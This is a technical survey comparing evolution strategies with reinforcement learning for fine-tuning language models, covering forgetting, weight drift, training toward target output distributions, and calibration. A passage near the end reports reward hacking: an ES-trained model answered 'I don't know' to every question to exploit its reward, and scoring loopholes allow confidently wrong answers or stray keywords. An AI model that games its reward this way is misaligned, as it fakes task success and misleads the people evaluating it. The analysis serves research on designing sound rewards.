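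Hayes and colleagues argue that such remedies add settings that are hard to tune and may conflict with the reward. One such remedy, Vector Policy Optimization, trains a model to produce sets of answers that do well on different parts of the reward, which raises pass@k but lowers pass@1. Hayes, Ba and their colleagues did not compare ES with Clip-Cov or KL-Cov, however, so their results show an advantage over common forms of RL but leave open whether ES beats RL designed to preserve variety.

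### What happens to other tasks

A model's range of answers on the trained task is a poor guide to its other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 200 Countdown puzzles and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

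Abdi and colleagues blame the size and spread of the weight changes. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had, and GRPO had left about 95% of them almost unchanged. They tested this on only one model and one held-out task.

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan trained Qwen3 4B on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading questions in turn, then used two other benchmarks to test for forgetting. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects, accuracy fell by 3.7 points under ES, from 77.5% to 73.8%, and rose by 0.8 points under GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, scores rose by 2.2 points under ES and fell by 1.3 points under GRPO.

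MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a score has a standard error of about 0.35 points, and a fall of 3.7 points is far too large to be chance. IFEval has only 541, so its standard error is about 1.7 points, and neither change on it is clearly real.

Models trained with ES also lost some of what they had learned earlier in the sequence. Over three seeds, Countdown accuracy under ES averaged 75.4% after the second task and 64.9% after the fourth, while under GRPO it stayed at about 70%. In a single run on Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO. These runs used 100 ES steps per task, and using 300 led to more forgetting.

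ES had one advantage in the sequence. It raised chemistry accuracy from about 64% to 69% before the model had trained on any chemistry, while GRPO produced little such gain.

Ba and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about ES. They say that it generally preserves other abilities and does so better than GRPO. That depends on the number of attempts, as the average changes over the five tasks that were not part of training show (in percentage points):

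| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, ES | pass@32, GRPO | pass@32, ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.3 | +1.5 | −1.6 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.9 | −0.5 | −1.6 | +0.2 |

GRPO did better on all three models when the models had one attempt, and ES did better when they had 32. The largest average drop under ES was half a point, far less than the damage Abdi and colleagues saw. Ba and colleagues suggest that damage came from overfitting to only 200 examples.

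### A random walk through the weights

Hoy and colleagues explain the forgetting by the noise that ES adds in directions that do not affect the training score. Each step moves the weights by about α/√N in every such direction, and the steps add up as a random walk. Over d directions and T steps, the expected squared distance from the starting weights is therefore

‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α²dT/N

With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30, the predicted squared distance is 7,500, so the predicted distance is 86.6. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3. For 200, 300 and 400 steps, the formula predicts 122.5, 150.0 and 173.2, and they measured 122.8, 150.0 and 173.0. The formula has no term for the task, and its predictions matched the measurements even though the task changed every 100 steps.

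In longer runs on one task, the squared distance grew 3.6% more slowly than predicted for Qwen and 2.4% faster than predicted for Llama. The main exceptions were the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network and hold very few of its weights. Ba and colleagues also found many of the largest ES changes in these layers.

GRPO's distance levelled off within about 50 steps. Once most responses to a prompt earn the same reward, GRPO changes the weights very little. ES's steps, however, stay about the same length, because normalisation scales even tiny differences in score to the same size. This would explain why, in the study by Abdi and colleagues, HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after Countdown accuracy had stopped rising.

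In these runs α was half of σ, so after 120 steps the random walk had taken the trained model about as far from the original as a single random perturbation would. Hoy and colleagues found that moving the original model in the direction ES had taken it reduced performance on held-out tasks about as much as moving it the same distance in a random direction. GRPO's direction did more harm per unit of distance, but GRPO moved the model only about a hundredth as far as ES did.

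### Why the two solutions connect

Mixing the weights of two trained models often produces a model that scores much worse than either, a problem researchers call a loss barrier. Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the ES and GRPO models in proportions of 25, 50 and 75%. They found no significant drop in accuracy, and some mixtures scored as well as or better than both the ES and GRPO models, even though the two methods had moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions.

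The random walk also explains this. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its score is 1 − (x − 1)², which does not depend on y. Training starts at (0, 0). GRPO moves to (1, 0), while ES moves to (1, 87) because noise has changed y. The two movements are almost at right angles, but every point on the line between (1, 0) and (1, 87) has x = 1 and scores 1. In a real model, a small number of directions affect the score, as x does here, and billions have no effect on it, like y. The two methods make similar progress in the directions that matter to the task, and nearly all of the distance between them lies in the other directions.

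A direction can be flat for Countdown and still matter for chemistry or general knowledge, and the changes in the output distribution are consistent with this. Training on Countdown shifted the model's answers to Countdown puzzles by 0.21 nats under ES and 0.38 under GRPO, in line with the lower KL divergence that Qiu and colleagues found for ES on concise answers. But relative to the shift on the trained task, ES shifted the other tasks more than twice as much as GRPO did, with an average ratio of 0.53 against 0.23. The ratio for ES varied widely over the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.41. GRPO also had a large effect on another task in one run, where training on chemistry shifted the model's answers to the reading questions by 4.4 nats, compared with a median of 0.04.

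### Overfitting or drift?

If the random walk causes the forgetting, a larger population should reduce it, even with the same small training set. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, tested this at Cognizant. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on 200 Countdown puzzles and measured six other tasks, including HellaSwag. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points, with standard deviations over three runs for the other tasks:

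| Method | Countdown | Average of six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ES, N = 30 | +45.3 | −5.2 ± 4.7 |
| ES, N = 128 | +48.6 | −0.6 ± 1.9 |
| ES, N = 256 | +48.4 | +0.3 ± 1.8 |
| ES, N = 30, anchored | +43.8 | −1.0 ± 2.4 |

The small training set cannot be the whole explanation, because the forgetting nearly disappeared with larger populations while the set stayed at 200 puzzles. Training on 200 GSM8K examples with a population of 30 also caused no pronounced forgetting on average. There were only three runs, and the standard deviations were large, but the trend with population size is the one expected from the random walk.

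A larger population costs more computation. The anchored version gets a similar result by pulling the weights back towards their original values after each ES step:

θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

Schweighofer and colleagues used λ = 10. If α was 0.0005, as in the main experiments by Qiu and colleagues, anchoring removes 0.5% of the accumulated change at every step, and the random walk levels off at about the distance it would otherwise reach in 100 steps. That is close to the distance a population of 128 reaches after 500 steps, and Schweighofer and colleagues did find that the two distances were similar. Anchoring added only 1% to 2% to the running time. If λ is too large, it also holds back learning on the new task.

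They also found that the losses were not always permanent. In one run, HellaSwag accuracy dropped by 8% over the first 300 steps and then returned to its original level. They therefore prefer to call the effect drift. A random walk could produce such a recovery, but a developer can't be sure what the accuracy will be when training stops.

GRPO also caused forgetting in some settings. When Schweighofer and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles with GRPO, its accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply despite a KL penalty. Across all models and tasks in their broader comparison, the median change in other abilities was −2.5 points for ES with a population of 30 and +0.3 for GRPO, and both methods produced large gains and losses in individual cases.

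How far the weights move does not determine how much a model forgets. Even with anchoring or a population of 256, ES moved the weights more than ten times as far as GRPO, yet the two methods shifted the output distribution on other tasks by similar amounts. All of these tests measured accuracy on questions with checkable answers. Schweighofer and colleagues leave to future work the questions of whether the drift also weakens a model's safety training and whether anchoring would protect that training.

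## Training toward a target output distribution

Developers sometimes train a model to give answers in chosen proportions. They may want answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, because both are acceptable and A is more common. A researcher simulating a survey with a model wants its answers to vary as the population's do. People who rely on a model's stated confidence want it to be calibrated, so that answers marked "80% sure" are right 80% of the time.

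A model meets such a target only if its answers occur in the right proportions, which no single answer can show. ES kept a wider range of answers than RL in *Beyond the Best Guess*, but a wide range can still have the wrong proportions.

### Why a fixed score favours one answer

Suppose every A earns a score r_A, every B earns r_B, and the model answers A with probability p. The expected reward is

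J = p r_A + (1 − p) r_B = r_B + p(r_A − r_B)

The expected reward is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end. If A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.3, a model that always answers A earns 0.7 on average, while a 70/30 mixture earns 0.58. With more than two answers, the expected reward is still a weighted average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the highest score. If A and B score the same, every mixture of them earns the same reward, so the reward does not favour a 70% share over any other.

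In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) defined a target distribution of very positive texts and used REINFORCE to train GPT-2, an early language model, rewarding each text in proportion to its target probability. The trained model wrote the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples.

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that expected reward itself causes this collapse, because the more common of two equally good answers gets the larger update. They say entropy bonuses and KL penalties only oppose this pressure. But a penalty can still produce a mixture, because it moves the optimum.

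### What a KL penalty changes

Let base(y) be the probability of answer y before training, and β the weight of the KL penalty. The objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / base(y))

Now define a distribution

p*(y) = base(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(p*(y) / base(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

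J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, p*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore p*. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives this proof.

From a 50/50 base, the odds of A against B become e^((r_A − r_B)/β). A 70/30 split has odds of 7 to 3, so A must score β ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847β more than B. With β = 0.04, the weight used in *DeepSeekMath*, the gap is only 0.034. A gap of 1, the usual difference between a right and a wrong answer, would make the odds about 72 billion to one.

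The right gap also depends on the base model. If the model already answers A 90% of the time, a gap of 0.847β raises that to 95.5%. Reaching 70% requires A to score 1.35β less than B. To match a survey this way, a developer would have to know the model's starting probabilities for every question and set a separate score for every answer.

Training may also fail to reach the optimum. When Khalifa and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty to train GPT-2 to write very positive texts, two sentences made up 80% of the samples. Each text scored 0 or 1, and with such a score, the optimal model gives the texts that score 1 the same relative probabilities as the base model does. The repetition therefore came from the training process rather than the objective.

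### Distribution matching

Instead of finding scores that happen to produce the right mixture, a developer can specify the mixture and train towards it. The method of Khalifa and colleagues has three steps:

1. Choose some features of the text and the share of outputs that should have each one. For example, half of all biographies should be about women.
2. Among all distributions with those shares, find the one closest to the base model. It has the form base(y) e^(Σ λᵢφᵢ(y)), divided by a constant, where φᵢ(y) is 1 if the text has feature i and 0 otherwise. The program finds the numbers λᵢ by reweighting a sample of the base model's outputs until the shares are right.
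3. Sample outputs and use backpropagation to make each one more likely, in proportion to its target probability divided by the probability of sampling it.

The ratio in step 3 falls as the model gives an answer more often. If the target is 70% A and 30% B and the model gives each answer 50% of the time, the ratio is 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so training raises the probability of A. Once the model reaches 70/30, both ratios are 1 and the average update is zero.

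For one feature, this target has the same form as the KL-regularised optimum, with λ in place of r/β. Khalifa and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies, and 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. Raising that to 50% requires λ = ln(0.926/0.074) = 2.53, so RL with a KL penalty would have the same optimum if each biography of a woman received an extra reward of 2.53β. A theorem by Korbak and colleagues shows how rewards for single texts can express such a target when there is a KL penalty and λ is known. They write that such rewards cannot express it, but this is true only without the penalty.

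Khalifa and colleagues trained one model to balance the sexes and another to change the shares of four professions together:

| Feature | Target (%) | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 7.4 | 36.7 |
| Art | 40 | 10.9 | 31.6 |
| Science | 40 | 1.5 | 20.1 |
| Business | 10 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| Sports | 10 | 19.5 | 11.9 |

Every share moved in the right direction, but those that had to rise a long way stopped well short of their targets.

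Korbak and colleagues made the method less noisy by subtracting a baseline. The ratio in step 3 averages 1 for outputs sampled from the model, if the target probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting 1 turns the ratios of 1.4 and 0.6 into +0.4 and −0.4 without changing the average update. In one test, the target was for every text to contain the word "amazing", which originally appeared in about one text in 10,000. With batches of 256, the share of texts containing the word reached 50% after about a million samples. Without the baseline, it never reached 50% at that batch size.

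These methods minimise KL(target, model), whereas RL with a KL penalty minimises KL(model, target). Both are zero at a perfect match, but they penalise missing answers differently. If the target is 70% A and 30% B and a model always answers A, KL(model, target) is 0.36 nats, while KL(target, model) is infinite because the model never gives B. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) generalises the approach to f-divergences, a family of measures that includes both orders of KL divergence and total variation distance, which is 0.3 in this example.

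Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied distribution matching to reasoning. Their target multiplies the base model's probability of a response by e^(15r), where r is its reward. A small extra network learns log Z for each prompt, and training minimises the square of

log Z + log π(y) − 15r(y) − log base(y)

This is zero for every response only when the model matches the target. Long responses made training unstable, so Zhu and colleagues divided the two log-probabilities by response length. They also normalised the rewards within each group, as GRPO does.

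Both changes alter the target. Because of the division by length, a difference of 0.01 in 15r between two 1,000-token responses changes their relative odds by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Normalisation makes r depend on the rewards of the other responses in the group, so the target shifts during training. FlowRL is therefore unsuited to hitting an exact 70/30 split, though it may be a good way to preserve variety.

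On six mathematics benchmarks, FlowRL averaged 48.4% accuracy with a 32-billion-weight model, against 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-weight model, the averages were 35.6%, 32.0% and 32.5%, respectively. When a language model rated the diversity of the solutions, FlowRL scored almost twice as high as PPO. Neither accuracy nor diversity measures how closely the outputs matched the target distribution.

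### Scoring a whole batch

A program can also score the composition of a batch. If s is the share of A among n answers, the score could be −(s − 0.7)², which is highest when the share is 70%. ES can use this score without modification because it needs only one score for each perturbed model.

Policy gradients can use it too, by treating the batch as one long output, but every answer then gets the same credit, even if the batch contains too many As. A better rule gives each B a reward of zero and each A a reward of 2(0.7 − s′), where s′ is the share of A among the other answers. The reward for A is negative when that share exceeds 0.7. The average update follows the correct gradient because the slope of −(p − 0.7)² is 2(0.7 − p), and s′ averages p regardless of which answer is being scored.

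Scoring a finite batch introduces a bias, whichever method does the training. The share s varies from batch to batch, so the average score is

E[−(s − 0.7)²] = −(p − 0.7)² − p(1 − p)/n

The last term is the variance of s. It shrinks as the model becomes more predictable, so the score partly rewards the model for being less random. Setting the slope to zero gives an optimum of

p = (0.7n − 0.5) / (n − 1)

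| Answers per batch | Share of A that maximises the score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.767 |
| 10 | 0.722 |
| 30 | 0.707 |
| 100 | 0.702 |

The bias is worse for lopsided targets. If the target is 90% A, any batch of five or fewer favours a model that always answers A.

Adding s(1 − s)/(n − 1) to the score removes the bias, because this term averages exactly p(1 − p)/n. With two answers, the corrected scores are −0.09 for two As, 0.21 for one of each and −0.49 for two Bs. Their average is highest at p = 0.7.

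The correction does not remove the sampling noise. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time, and two perturbations change that to 59% and 61%. Their average scores differ by 0.004, but with ten answers each score has a standard deviation of about 0.047. Each perturbed model would need about 600 answers to reduce the standard deviation to 0.004. Larger perturbations or averaging over many prompts would make the difference easier to detect.

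Sinha and colleagues built a related correction into GRPO with IPS-GRPO, which divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the group. Suppose answer A earns 0.7 and answer B earns 0.3. In a group of ten with five As, the adjusted rewards are 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so A becomes more likely. With seven As, both adjusted rewards are 1 and the probabilities don't change. With eight, A gets 0.875 and B gets 1.5, so A becomes less likely. The adjusted reward is the same ratio as in step 3 of distribution matching, but uses observed shares instead of computed probabilities.

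Small groups also bias this method. In a group of two, only a mixed pair gives any signal, and A always gets the higher reward, 1.4 against 0.6, so the model ends up always answering A. If GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, the balance point is about 88% A for groups of four and 71% for groups of ten.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a grid game with a known target distribution. In two dimensions, the distance between the model's distribution and the target was 0.028 for both GRPO and FlowRL, and 0.003 for IPS-GRPO. In four dimensions, the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. They also trained language models on puzzles with many valid answers and measured the share of those answers that each model found:

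| Puzzle | GRPO (%) | FlowRL (%) | IPS-GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean programs | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These are large gains from a small change to a gradient-based method's reward. But the method needs a rule for which responses count as the same answer. If all the responses in a group differ, each has the same share, and dividing the reward by that share has no effect on GRPO.

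### What greedy decoding hides

In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, ES used greedy decoding, which cannot show how often a model would give each answer when sampled. Models that assign A a probability of 51%, 70% or 99% all answer A every time. Each gets a batch score of −0.09, while a model that prefers B gets −0.49. The score therefore rewards raising the probability of A above 50%, but does not favour 70% over any other value above 50%. When users sample from the trained model, the share of A answers could be anything above half.

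Sampling the answers during training solves this but adds the noise described above. If each answer is a single token, such as A or B, a program can instead read its probability p directly from the model and compute −(p − 0.7)². ES can use this score, which has no sampling noise or bias. But backpropagation can compute the score's exact gradient, which removes the main reason for using ES.

The same is true of multiple-choice surveys. A developer can use ordinary supervised training to make each person's recorded answer more likely. The average log-probability of those answers is highest when the model's distribution matches the population's. RL and ES are more useful when the target concerns a property of long texts, such as topic, that only a separate program can measure.

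### ES and knowledge of a model's own limits

None of the main studies of ES on language models compares it with RL on an explicit target distribution, and such a comparison may not exist yet. The nearest is a comparison on metacognition, a model's ability to tell what it knows. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. They asked each question in one prompt and, in a separate prompt, asked whether the model knew the answer. The reward depended on both replies:

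| Answer | Says it knows | Says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

The main measure, d′, compares how often the model says "yes" to the second prompt when its answer is right and when it is wrong. It converts each share into a position on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. A value of 0 means that "yes" carries no information. Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, their published rates imply the shares in the first two columns:

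| Training | "Yes" when right (%) | "Yes" when wrong (%) | d′ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 50 | 0.20 | 42.9 |
| PPO | 47 | 35 | 0.31 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 51 | 25 | 0.70 | 42.8 |
| ES | 58 | 23 | 0.93 | 41.9 |

On the 3-billion-weight model, d′ rose from 0.29 to 0.87 with GRPO and to 1.02 with ES. ES also raised accuracy from 35.7% to 51.2%, while GRPO left it almost unchanged. On two A100 chips, training the smaller model took 3.8 hours with ES and 16.3 hours with GRPO.

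These results favour ES, but the RL runs had little tuning. They used groups of only four responses, and the tuning covered one learning rate and three weights for the KL penalty. ES scored about 6 million pairs of responses. The statistical tests used bootstrapping, which probably captures variation between test questions but not between training runs.

Park and colleagues chose ES partly because backpropagation cannot compute a gradient across two separate prompts. That is a problem for supervised training, but RL uses the score only as a multiplier, and GRPO, which trains this way, did improve d′.

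In a further test, a model first learned fictional facts and was then trained on TriviaQA to judge its own knowledge. Accuracy on the fictional facts fell only from 51.6% to 51.1% with ES, but almost to zero with PPO and GRPO. In most of the earlier comparisons, ES had caused more forgetting than GRPO.

Cognizant describes the result as improved calibration, but the paper treats calibration as a separate goal that its reward does not train for. If a model has a probability q of being right, saying "yes" earns 2q on average and saying "no" earns 1. The average reward is again a straight-line function of the probability of saying "yes", so the best policy is to always say "yes" when q is above 0.5 and "no" when it is below. After training, the probabilities of "yes" did move towards 0 and 1, although 36% of the smaller model's "yes" replies still accompanied wrong answers.

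Park and colleagues also tested a gradient-based method designed for calibration. On the smaller model, it cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 80.4% to 7.8%, but raised d′ only to 0.43. They do not report this gap for the ES-trained models.

One way to train calibration is to have the model state a confidence c between 0 and 1, then give it −(1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. The average score is

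−(c − q)² − q(1 − q)

which is highest when c equals q. A fixed score works here because the best output is a single statement, "70%", and not a mixture. Greedy decoding causes no difficulty for the same reason.

### How a model can game the target

The last term of that score, −q(1 − q), creates a loophole that lets a model get full marks by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. A model trained with ES learned a similar exploit when Park and colleagues rewarded only agreement between the "yes" or "no" and the correctness of the answer. It replied "I don't know" to every factual question, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. With a lower learning rate, accuracy fell to 35.7%. The combined reward closes this loophole because a wrong answer never scores higher than a correct one.

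Calibrated confidence can also be uninformative. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

A survey target can hide larger errors. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 90% of younger people and 50% of older people answer yes, which makes 70% overall. All three of these models match the overall figure:

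| Model | Younger (%) | Older (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for both groups | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Ignores age | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Reverses the groups | 50 | 90 | 70 |

A batch score based on the overall share is the same for all three. Similarly, if a batch contains ten wordings of a question, a model can reach 70% A by always answering A to seven of them and B to the other three, which is the only way to reach it with greedy decoding.

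The way a program measures a feature can create another loophole. In one experiment, Korbak and colleagues counted a text as science if it contained at least one word from a list. A model scored only on the share of its texts that counted could do well by adding a stray word from the list to texts about something else. The researchers' target distribution discourages this by keeping texts with the same features in the same proportions as in the base model, so most of the texts that count should be ones the base model might naturally have written.

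Setting a target for each group prevents errors in different groups from cancelling out. Khalifa and colleagues similarly trained a separate model to write about each profession, with a target of 50% women. The models reached 31.9% for sports, 36.6% for art, 37.7% for business and 28.8% for science. Separate targets need more data. If a batch of 100 answers covers ten groups equally, each group has only ten answers. For a 70% target, the uncorrected score is then best on average at 72%, and each group's measured share has a standard deviation of about 14 points.
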